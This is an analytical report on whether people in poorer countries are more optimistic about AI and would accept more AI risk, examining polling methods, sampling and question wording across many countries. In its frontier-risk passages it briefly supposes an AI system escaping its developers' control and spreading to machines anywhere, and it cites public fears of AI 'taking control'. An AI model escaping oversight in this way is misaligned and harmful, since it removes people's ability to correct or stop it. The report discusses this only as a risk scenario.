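# Why attitudes toward AI risk differ between richer and poorer countries

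## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Pollsters who ask about artificial intelligence (AI) in many countries usually find more hope in poorer countries than in richer ones. The polling company Gallup published one such survey, covering 37 countries, in September 2026. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found more optimism than concern across the whole group, but a lot of worry in Western countries. Adults with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

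Some commentators infer from results like these that people with pressing material needs will accept more danger in exchange for progress, so a cautious global policy on AI would suit rich countries at the expense of poor ones. If they are right, any international agreement to restrict the most capable AI systems would have a legitimacy problem, because most people live outside the rich countries. But governments and companies could also cite the hopefulness of Indians or Kenyans to justify exposing them to dangers they never agreed to, if the inference is wrong.

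### Caution as a luxury

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University who has worked with young internet users in India and refugees in Brazil and Namibia, makes the argument most directly. "It's a luxury to be pessimistic," she told Abdelsattar (2025) in *'Fear is a privilege'*. In her account, people in the West think about what they might lose, while people in the Global South (a loose name for most of Africa, Asia and Latin America) think about what they might gain. Recent experience also gives people in the Global South some reason to expect good things from the next technology. In India, for example, mobile data used to cost more than most people could pay, but it is now among the cheapest in the world, and millions have come online as a result.

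Her stronger point is that chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise have. In *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, an interview in the development-policy magazine D+C, Arora describes children whose parents can't help with homework or pay a tutor. She grants that chatbots make things up, but says these children would otherwise have no help. She also cites women in Afghanistan, whom the Taliban have shut out of schools and health care, and who use chatbots for learning and conversation. Deciding whether to use a chatbot is different for a patient who has no doctor to see instead.

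Arora (2025) makes the scholarly version of the argument in *The privilege of pessimism*, calling the Western mood "pessimism paralysis". She accepts that fears about new technology are legitimate and that surveillance and control are real risks, but argues that going online still gives young people a little more freedom than they had. Elsewhere she points to billionaires who build bunkers against catastrophe, a literal example of pessimism as a luxury good.

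Development economists make a similar claim in drier terms. Grigorian, in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that governments already deep in debt have little money for AI industrial policy but can still improve governance and help businesses use existing AI. If that is the route they can afford, rules that slow adoption would harm them. People's Daily's *AI有望成为发展中国家的“追赶加速器”* (2026) reports that the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 also presents AI as a new opportunity for development. The article's headline describes AI as a likely "catch-up accelerator" for developing countries.

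A South China Morning Post columnist applies the argument to policy. According to Smith's *AI Pessimism is a Luxury the Global South Cannot Afford*, an AI-generated summary of the column, the columnist argues that countries with urgent needs in farming, health care and schooling cannot wait for perfect rules or risk-free products. Smith says only that the columnist probably also objects to restrictive international regulation, so the column is weak evidence that the argument's supporters oppose such regulation.

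The strongest form of the claim is roughly that a given improvement in health or schooling is worth more where people have less of it, and that people there often have no existing alternative. On this view, delay therefore also harms people, and the same degree of caution could do a great deal of harm in Malawi even if it did little in Denmark.

A country can need a technology badly and still get little out of it, because greater need makes each benefit more valuable without helping to deliver it. Mobile phones did spread across Africa where landlines never had, and M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money system, lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty. But as the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) points out in *The Next Great Divergence*, many low-income countries still struggle to supply basic electricity and broadband.

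### Less protection and little say

The main reply is that poorer countries are also less able to cope when AI goes wrong. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that developers in the Global North build most of the technology, while its effects fall disproportionately on Global South countries with weak institutions. For example, a clerk who loses a job to software has a harder time in a country without unemployment insurance, and a hospital without IT staff takes longer to recover from a cyberattack.

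According to Global Voices' *Does AI really have the power to positively transform the lives of the global majority?* (2025), people in these countries also have few ways to seek redress, and local critics have far fewer resources than firms in Europe or North America. In Macquarie University's *AI promises growth in Southeast Asia* (2026), the researcher Govand Azeez thinks Southeast Asia may end up depending on technology it neither owns nor controls, even as promoters of AI there talk of up to $1 trillion in growth by 2030.

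"Little say" describes some countries better than others. China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents by UNDP's count, yet the World Bank still listed it as a middle-income country in July 2025. The complaint fits Rwanda much better. In *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, published in The New Times, a Rwandan commentator writes that Western scientists argue intensely about the dangers of AI while the debate has barely started in much of the Global South, and that poorer countries need to join it.

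The two sides disagree less about the facts than one might expect. Arora told D+C that nobody has a meaningful way to hold the big technology companies to account. She wants protection for children and action on deepfake abuse, for which her lab is working with Google on a safety protocol. Both sides also start from the premise that institutions are weak. Arora focuses on how a chatbot can partly replace a missing clinic, while Abungu and colleagues focus on the lack of a safety net. Both descriptions can be accurate, and which matters more depends on the harm in question.

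Arora's description seems the better one for a homework chatbot, because the family that uses it gets the benefit, bears most of the harm, and can stop using it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could also harm people who never used or approved of it. As of December 2026, these models work as agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Such abilities could also help a small group attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and a system that escaped its developers' control could run on machines in any country. Frontier risk refers to very large harms of this kind. Almost all of Arora's examples concern everyday tools, so they give little guidance on how much frontier risk anyone should accept.

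### Four meanings of "accepting more risk"

The claim that poorer countries accept more risk runs together four things. Take two farmers who can get planting advice from a chatbot.

- Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is. One farmer thinks the chatbot gives ruinous advice once in a thousand times, and the other thinks once in twenty.
- Risk preference is how willing a person is to take a gamble whose odds are known. Offered $50 for certain or a coin toss for $110, one farmer takes the cash and the other tosses the coin.
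- Acceptable risk is the largest risk a person or society would take for a given benefit. A farmer with no other source of advice may put up with an error rate that a farmer with an agronomist on the phone would refuse.
- Support for regulation is whether a person wants the government to make and enforce rules. Either farmer may want officials to test the chatbot first.

Acceptable risk can change while perception and preference stay exactly where they were, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a technology brings a person a gain *B* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it goes badly, that the chance of its going badly is *p*, and that the person simply compares the averages. The gamble breaks even when *pL* = (1 − *p*)*B*, so the largest acceptable risk is

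*p* = *B* / (*B* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the person accepts a risk of up to 10%. If the gain rises to 30 because the need is greater, the limit rises to 25%, which illustrates the luxury argument. If the loss then rises to 270 because the person has no insurance and no court to turn to, the limit falls back to 10%. Abungu and colleagues could therefore accept everything Arora says about *B* and still reach the opposite conclusion, if *L* grows at least as fast.

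A question about feelings, such as Gallup's, does not isolate any of the four. Someone who feels positive about AI may think the harms unlikely, expect large benefits, enjoy taking risks, or never have considered the harms. The wording also matters a great deal. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people were pessimistic when asked about jobs and economic inequality in another 37-country survey, which the Pew Research Center published in the same month as Gallup's. Support for regulation is even less closely tied to general mood, because people can like a technology and still want it regulated, just as many people who love flying want aircraft inspected.

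### Which countries count as poorer

"Global South" is a poor guide to income. Arora's examples of hopeful places include the United Arab Emirates, which is richer per person than much of Europe. This report uses the World Bank's more exact income classes, and "poorer countries" means the three classes below high income. Each July the Bank sorts countries by gross national income per person, converted to US dollars at an exchange rate smoothed over three years. In its July 2025 list, low-income countries had $1,135 or less per person, lower-middle-income countries up to $4,495, upper-middle-income countries up to $13,935, and high-income countries more than that. India and Kenya were lower-middle-income, and Brazil and China were upper-middle-income. Circumstances vary widely among the billions of people in poorer countries, so a finding about Brazil may not hold in Malawi.

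Many researchers use the Human Development Index (HDI) instead. UNDP scores each country from 0 to 1 on life expectancy, schooling, and income per person, then multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The income score uses a logarithm, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. A country can rank differently on the two systems. Sri Lanka was lower-middle-income on the World Bank's 2025 list, but its high life expectancy and good schooling put it in the UN's "high" band for human development. So if hope about AI falls as HDI rises, the cause could be schooling, or the older populations that come with longer lives, and have little to do with material need.

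### Who answers the surveys

Survey researchers mainly use representative samples or online panels, and in poorer countries the choice can change the result. For a representative sample, they select respondents so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being chosen, which often means sending interviewers to people's homes. An online panel is a pool of internet users who take surveys, usually for a small reward. The pool resembles the population fairly well in Denmark, but in a poorer country it leans urban, young and educated.

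UNDP estimates that roughly a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and finds that women in South Asia are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone. Suppose that 70% of a country's internet users are hopeful about AI, but only 40% of everyone else is. If a quarter of adults are offline, the national figure is 62.5%. If half are offline, it is 55%. An online panel shows 70% in both cases. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the country's mix of ages and sexes, but they are still using young women with smartphones to represent young women without them.

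Online panels also leave out some of the most cautious people because they are cautious. Arora told Abdelsattar that many women stay off the internet because of deepfake pornography and misogyny, and called this a rational response to an unsafe place. These women have weighed a risk of digital technology and decided not to take it. As one would expect, the gap between richer and poorer countries looks large in online surveys and weak, or even reversed, in surveys that also reach people offline.

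### From countries to people

Even a perfectly measured gap between countries would not show that poverty makes a person hopeful about AI. Drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using figures from the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower rates of illiteracy, yet immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where the existing residents could read.

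The same thing could easily happen with AI. In the invented figures below, half the people in each country are poor by local standards.

| Share hopeful about AI | Poorer half | Better-off half | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer country | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Poorer country | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The poorer country is far more hopeful, but within both countries the people with the least money are the least hopeful. A reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that people in greater need are more hopeful.

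Comparing richer and poorer people within a country helps to distinguish between Arora's explanations. If need makes people hopeful, poor people should be more hopeful than their better-off neighbours. If people are hopeful because they have seen technology improve their own lives, hope should be strongest among those who already have phones and data plans, who are seldom the poorest. If years of fast growth have made a whole nation hopeful, personal income might make little difference. Only the first explanation fits the idea that hardship makes people willing to take more risk.

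## Measuring the gap between richer and poorer countries

The polling company Ipsos has probably done more than anyone else to spread the idea that people in poorer countries like AI better. It surveyed 19,504 adults online in 28 countries for *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) and put the finding in the title of its press release, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022).

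Ipsos has run the survey every year since. Its *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries. In India, 79% of respondents agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, as did 76% in Indonesia, compared with 33% in the United States and 26% in Canada. The gap between India and Canada is 53 points.

Ipsos also asks the same people whether AI products make them nervous. They can agree with both statements, and many do. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, often in the same person. The regional averages for 2026 look like this:

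| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

North Americans are unusually nervous about AI, but the other three regions are within five points of each other on nervousness. Latin America and Europe differ a lot in excitement but hardly at all in nervousness.

The averages have changed little since ChatGPT appeared, except that nervousness rose from 39% to 52% between the surveys of late 2021 and mid-2023 and has stayed near that level. But people in some rich countries have become more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, shows that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024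 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2. In 2026, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos had also surveyed in 2025.

### Other online surveys

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Trust in AI was also higher in those three countries. (It was just as high in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich.)

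The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. That adjustment helps, but it can't correct for the absence of people who are offline. Stanford HAI points out that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more AI use in countries with higher GDP per person. So the survey probably represents office workers in Lagos fairly well but provides little information about Nigeria as a whole.

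In a 21-country survey for UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, 70% of respondents in countries with low or medium HDI scores expected AI to make them more productive, and two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. These answers are good evidence that people foresee benefits, but they don't measure what the same people think of the dangers.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the AI company Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude also sorted the transcripts and scored each interviewee's overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7. The share of interviewees with negative feelings ranged from 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. About 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa raised no concerns, twice the share in Western Europe.

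Everyone in that study already used Claude and had presumably found it useful, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Only about 2,000 of the interviewees lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, where Claude users are a very small part of the population. Even so, feelings differed by region among people who had chosen the same product. The gap was about 11 points, far less than the 40 or more between India or Indonesia and the United States in Ipsos's data.

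### Going to people's homes

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) used nationally representative samples in 25 countries, nine of them poorer: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Interviewers spoke to people face to face in those nine countries and Israel, and by telephone in most rich countries. Pew used panels in the United States and Australia, but it recruits American members from randomly chosen home addresses, so they represent the country much better than people who sign up on a website.

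Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and respondents chose one of three answers. Averaging the countries in each group, and giving each country equal weight, produces this:

| Answer | 16 high-income countries | 9 poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 36% | 32% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 41% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 16% |
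| No answer | 3% | 12% |

The share of people who were mainly excited was the same in both groups. The share who were mainly concerned was less than five points lower in the poorer countries, and individual countries varied far more than that. It was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In Brazil it was 48%, close to the highest figure, and in Kenya it was 31%, just below the median of 34%.

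Part of the remaining gap comes from people who gave no answer. In India they made up 26% of the sample, and in Nigeria 20%. They count towards the total but can't count as concerned, so they pull down every other figure. Dividing by the people who did answer gives a fairer comparison:

| | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, everyone | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| India, those who answered | 26% | 53% | 22% |
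| Nigeria, everyone | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| Nigeria, those who answered | 30% | 45% | 25% |

After this correction, Indians and Nigerians are still less worried than people in most other countries, though Nigeria is now level with Germany, and Kenya is almost exactly at the median. When the same correction is applied to every country, the average share of people who are mainly concerned is 37% in the high-income countries and 35% in the poorer ones.

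Even this may understate concern in poorer countries, because people who don't answer probably differ from those who do. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, note that in several countries, older people and people with less education were less likely to answer. Members of these groups who do answer tend to be more concerned.

A deeper problem with the figures for poorer countries is that many respondents had never heard of AI. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about it. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) In Kenya, 49% of adults said they had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10% declined to say how it made them feel. So at least 39% of Kenyan adults described their feelings about something they had only just heard of, when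 the interviewer explained it. In Indonesia the figure is at least 38%. These answers are first impressions and could easily change.

### Where poorer regions were more worried

The survey with the widest reach is the *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries, including many people without internet access. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

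| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

These results reverse the usual pattern. In all four African regions, more people expected AI to harm than to help, and clear majorities expected harm in Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda. Finns and Swedes were among the most hopeful people in the world. The 2019 poll, which covered 142 countries, had a similar overall result. In the countries Gallup surveyed both times, 40% of people expected AI to help in 2019 and 39% did in 2021.

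The survey is too old to base policy on, and I would be wary of relying on its result today.

Both polls came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so many respondents must have pictured a robot rather than a chatbot. By 2025, Kenyans no longer stood out as especially worried in Pew's survey. Opinion may have changed, or the word "robots" may have alarmed people. The poll is good evidence that poverty doesn't automatically make people hopeful about a new technology, but weaker evidence about what East Africans think of AI now.

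By a rough estimate from the same poll, being offline explains only part of East Africans' wariness of AI. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, against 28% of people without it. Only 29% of people in Eastern Africa had been online in the previous month. If East Africans with and without access had matched the world averages, about 33% would have expected AI to mostly help (0.29 × 44 + 0.71 × 28), but only 22% did.

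### Indonesia at 76% and at 14%

Careful pollsters can seem to contradict each other, as Ipsos and Pew do on Indonesia. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 76% of Indonesians were excited about AI products. In Pew's survey a year earlier, 14% were more excited than concerned.

Most of that difference comes from the wording of the questions. An Indonesian who is both excited and worried can agree with both Ipsos's statement about excitement and its statement about nervousness. Pew asks for a single answer, and 49% of Indonesians chose "equally concerned and excited". Adding them to the 14% gives 63% who are at least as excited as they are concerned. That leaves 13 points for other differences, including the sample, the year, and whether the question was about AI products or the use of AI in daily life.

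In the United States, by contrast, 10% were mainly excited and 38% were equally excited and concerned. The total of 48% is well above the 33% in Ipsos's survey.

| | Indonesia | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI products (online, 2026) | 76% | 33% | 43 points |
| At least as excited as concerned (2025) | 63% | 48% | 15 points |
| More excited than concerned (2025) | 14% | 10% | 4 points |

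So the choice of wording can widen a gap from 4 points to 15. The other 28 points must come from something else, most likely who answered and how readily they agree with statements. The conversion is rough, because some people say "equally" when they feel little excitement or concern, and some who are mainly concerned are also a bit excited. A clean test would be to ask an online panel and a representative sample the same question in the same country and month.

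### Excitement differs more than worry

Indonesia could be an exception, so this comparison uses every country that both pollsters covered. Ipsos's *Global Views on A.I. 2023* has full results for 31 countries, and 21 of them are also in Pew's 2025 survey. Of those 21, 14 are high-income and seven are poorer. The first three rows below are averages of Ipsos's figures, and the last two are averages of Pew's.

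| | 14 high-income countries | 7 poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI products | 45% | 66% |
| See more benefits than drawbacks | 46% | 66% |
| Nervous about AI products | 51% | 51% |
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 33% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 15% |

Surprisingly, the third row shows that people in the poorer countries were exactly as nervous as people in the rich ones, even though the online survey was biased towards educated city-dwellers. The difference was that people in the poorer countries were much more excited.

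Correlations with the World Bank's figures for GDP per person show the same pattern. *Visualizing Global Attitudes Towards AI*, from the data graphics site Voronoi, compares an earlier set of Ipsos answers with GDP and concludes that wealthier populations are more sceptical. This holds for the question about benefits, where the correlation between GDP per person and seeing more benefits than drawbacks is about −0.72 across the 31 countries surveyed in 2023. The correlation with nervousness is weaker, at about 0.37.

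Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and the share of people mainly concerned about AI is about 0.34. With so few countries, statisticians usually wouldn't rule out chance unless a correlation reached about 0.4. Counting only people who answered the question lowers the correlation to about 0.22, and also leaving out the United States, which is both very rich and very worried, lowers it to about 0.09.

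These surveys suggest that people in poorer countries expect a larger gain *B* in the break-even sum from the previous section, but give little reason to think that they see a smaller chance of harm *p* or a smaller loss *L*. A person who expects more from AI might reasonably accept more risk from it and still be worried.

### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which researchers call agreement bias. This can distort comparisons between countries if it is more common in some than in others. Ipsos's questions are susceptible to it because nearly all of them ask people whether they agree with a statement.

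India looks like an example of this. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2025* (2025), 65% of Indians were excited about AI products and 66% were nervous about them, both 13 points above the world average. Indians were also more likely than average to trust both AI and humans not to discriminate. They may have stronger feelings about everything. But subtracting nervousness from excitement gives −1 for India, the same as the world average.

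Subtracting the share of people nervous about AI from the share excited about it is a useful check on agreement bias, since a person who agrees with everything adds one to each side and cancels out. A gap remains between some regions even after the subtraction. In 2026 the result was +9 in Latin America, −11 in Europe and −36 in North America. Agreement bias would have raised nervousness in Latin America along with excitement, but nervousness there was the lowest of the four regions. So Latin Americans who answer online surveys do seem to feel better about AI than Europeans who answer them.

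The problem is clearer in questions about knowledge. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, 84% of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share of any country, while the Japanese came last with 43%. In Pew's survey two years later, 43% of Indonesians said they had never heard of AI, and the Japanese were the most likely to say they had heard a lot about it. Some of the difference comes from Ipsos's online sample, since Indonesians who are online know more about AI than Indonesians in general. But that can't explain why Japan moved from last place to first. Japanese respondents are probably more reluctant to claim that they understand something.

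Sweden's rank also differs between surveys. Swedes were the least excited about AI in Ipsos's 2023 survey, at 32%. But when Pew made people choose between excitement and concern, 22% of Swedes were mainly excited, the same share as in South Korea and lower only than in Israel.

### How much the sample matters

In its 2023 report, Ipsos listed 14 countries where respondents were more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population. The list includes 12 of the 13 countries with the most excited respondents, all except South Korea. It is therefore very hard to tell from Ipsos's data whether a country is hopeful about AI or whether only its better-off people take surveys.

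A sample that leans towards educated and affluent people will overstate excitement about AI products. Across all countries in the 2023 survey, 61% of people with higher incomes were excited about them, compared with 50% of people with lower incomes. The figures were 59% for people with more education and 47% for those with less. Such a sample won't understate nervousness, because nervousness barely varied with income or education.

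These differences are too small to produce a 21-point gap between countries on their own. Even a sample of only highly educated people would be just about 12 points more excited than a sample with none. But these figures only compare people who are online, and the attitudes of people an online panel misses probably differ more. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who go online less often.

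India's results come closest to an experiment on how online-only polling affects answers. Ipsos polled every country except India entirely online in 2023, and 66% of Indians said they were excited about AI. In the online sample of 2026, 79% did, although Ipsos reports that attitudes worldwide had hardly changed since 2023. Indians may have become more excited about AI in those three years, but much of the 13-point rise could come from the change in who was surveyed.

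Pew's method also has a weakness. Its interviewers met people in person in the poorer countries but mostly telephoned them in the rich ones, so the data can't easily separate any effect of an interviewer's presence from the effect of income. In Israel, the only rich country with face-to-face interviews, 16% of respondents gave no answer, compared with at most 6% in any other rich country. Some of the non-answers in India and Nigeria may therefore be due to the interview setting. Even with this problem, Pew's representative samples seem a better guide to a country than unrepresentative samples that avoid it.

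### Missing countries and rich optimists

Very few of these surveys cover the poorest countries. Of the 31 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2023, only India is below upper-middle-income on the World Bank's 2025 list. Most of the "poorer countries" in the Ipsos survey are places like Mexico, Malaysia and Turkey, where the average person is several times richer than in Malawi. Pew covers three lower-middle-income countries (India, Kenya and Nigeria) and no low-income ones. The World Risk Poll does cover low-income countries, and poorer regions look more worried in it than in the other surveys.

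If material need makes people hopeful about AI, the effect should be strongest in the poorest countries, but the surveys that people usually cite for this argument don't cover those countries.

Some very rich countries are hopeful about AI, too. Singapore has a higher GDP per person than nearly anywhere else, and in Ipsos's 2023 survey 64% of Singaporeans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, the same share as in Brazil. Leaving Singapore out strengthens the correlation with GDP from −0.72 to about −0.83. Singapore's sample is one of the 14 that Ipsos flags, so the survey may somewhat exaggerate its hopefulness.

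South Korea is a clearer exception to the pattern of richer countries being less hopeful about AI. In Ipsos's 2023 online survey, 76% of South Koreans were excited about AI. In 2025, they were the least concerned of all the publics Pew surveyed, mostly by phone or in person. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's poll, 70% expected AI to mostly help and 15% expected it to mostly harm, the most favorable balance of any country polled. Three pollsters asked different questions and got similar results, which is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. China, an upper-middle-income country, was also very hopeful in the Lloyd's poll, at 56% to 13%. Region seems to matter at least as much as income here, so readers of a chart that plots hope against GDP can easily mistake an East Asian pattern for an effect of poverty.

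### A checklist for reading these surveys

- Find out how the pollster reached people. If the survey was online, look up what share of adults in each country use the internet.
- Read the exact question. Agreeing that AI is exciting is compatible with being worried about it, while a forced choice hides people who feel both.
- Look for a negative question in the same survey, and subtract one answer from the other.
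- Check how many people gave no answer, and recalculate without them.
- Check how many had heard of AI before the interview.
- See which income classes the countries belong to. A survey without low-income countries can't show what people there think.
- Take out one or two unusual countries, such as the United States or Singapore, and see whether the pattern survives.
- Ask what kind of AI respondents had in mind. None of the main questions here was about catastrophe, so none of them measures how much frontier risk people would accept.

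## Separating attitudes to everyday AI from attitudes to frontier risk

A person in Jakarta who calls AI exciting is probably thinking of a chatbot or a translation app, because most pollsters ask about everyday uses of AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that "products and services using AI" made them nervous. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether people had heard of AI, its interviewers described it as designed to learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", which few people would connect with a frontier risk such as an engineered pandemic.

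Some pollsters ask about particular uses of AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 29-country survey by the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, and 57% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car.

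Pollsters ask about more dangerous AI less often, and seldom outside rich countries. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a poll in nine countries, all high-income, on testing powerful AI. YouGov asked people in Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction. Between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled only American adults and found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe.

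| Pollster | What people were asked about | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | "products and services using AI" | 32, several of them poorer |
| Pew Research Center | More use of AI in daily life | 25, nine of them poorer |
| Bautista and colleagues | Jobs, driverless cars, robot surgery | 29, including the Philippines |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Testing of powerful AI | 9, all rich |
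| YouGov | Likely causes of human extinction | Western countries only |
| Future of Life Institute | A pause on advanced AI | United States only |

Academic research has the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. More than a quarter of the studies were about the United States, and only about a tenth compared countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, has two groups of questions on extinction risk, one covering a single country and the other covering two.

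### Fifteen countries in 2026

Public First, a London research firm, made the best recent attempt to ask about large-scale risk in both richer and poorer countries. It polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report in June 2026. Seven of the countries were poorer (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam), though none was low-income.

Just over a third of respondents across 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). Loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears, along with job losses. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". So a good number of ordinary people worry about something close to frontier risk. But GZERO Media gives these results for all 15 countries together,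 so we can't tell from them whether Nigerians worry about losing control more or less than Canadians do.

The country ranking comes from a different question about whether AI will make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians gave the most negative answers on balance, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians gave the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians.

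That ranking does not measure how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of improving society and a 10% chance of destroying it could naturally answer "better", because that is by far the more likely outcome. Someone who sees no danger at all would give the same answer. Both count as optimists, even though most people would consider a 10% chance of disaster intolerable in a power station.

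American pessimism about AI is also a poor guide to attitudes toward frontier risk. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico report on the poll, lists misinformation, deepfakes and job losses as Americans' leading worries. American opinion also shifted much too quickly for a change in national income to explain. In 2025, 40% of Americans expected AI to make society better and 36% expected it to make society worse. A year later the figures were 31% and 40%, a 13-point fall in the balance.

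### Who brings up extinction unasked

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users provide the only regional comparison of unprompted worry about catastrophe. Anthropic counted a concern as existential risk if an interviewee talked about AI becoming uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned with humanity, or about extinction. Only 6.7% of interviewees did, the lowest share of the 13 main concerns, while the most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7%. Interviewees in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America raised fewer concerns, and these tended to be about unreliability and jobs rather than existential risk.

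That 6.7% probably understates worry about frontier risk. Fears of bioweapons and cyberattacks were counted in a separate category, malicious use, which 13% of interviewees mentioned, though it also includes ordinary scams. The interview format also made people less likely to mention catastrophe. After asking about hopes, the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", so someone who had just described a patient maths tutor would tend to think of a tutor that gets the maths wrong.

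Some of the regional difference in mentions of extinction arises because more interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa raised no concerns at all (18%, against 8% in North America). Even if people who raised concerns mentioned extinction equally often in both regions, the overall figure for Sub-Saharan Africa would be about a tenth lower than North America's.

### Mentioning, worrying and wanting limits

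People mention a danger unprompted only if they have heard of it, worry about it and think of it at that moment. If a pollster describes the danger to them, they need only be worried about it, so the way the question is asked can change which country looks more worried.

In Pew Research Center's survey, only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Presumably even fewer have heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the invented example below, people who know that argument are equally worried in both countries, and 30% of those who worry mention it without being asked.

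| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard the argument | 60% | 20% |
| Worried, among those who have heard it | 40% | 40% |
| Bring it up unasked | 7% | 2% |
| Worried when asked, if 25% of newcomers worry | 34% | 28% |
| Worried when asked, if 50% of newcomers worry | 44% | 48% |

Unprompted mentions are three times as common in the richer country, only because more people there know the argument. Once the pollster explains it, how the two countries rank depends on the first impressions of people who have just heard of the danger. The poorer country has twice as many of these people, so its result would be more sensitive to the pollster's exact wording.

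Surveys show some signs of this. Southeast Asian Claude users were among the least negative in Anthropic's interviews. But when interviewers asked specifically about jobs, driverless cars and robot surgery, Bautista and colleagues found that concern about all three was highest in the Philippines, which the World Bank's 2025 list classes as lower-middle-income. The two groups of respondents differ a lot, so the comparison isn't a clean test. Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes.

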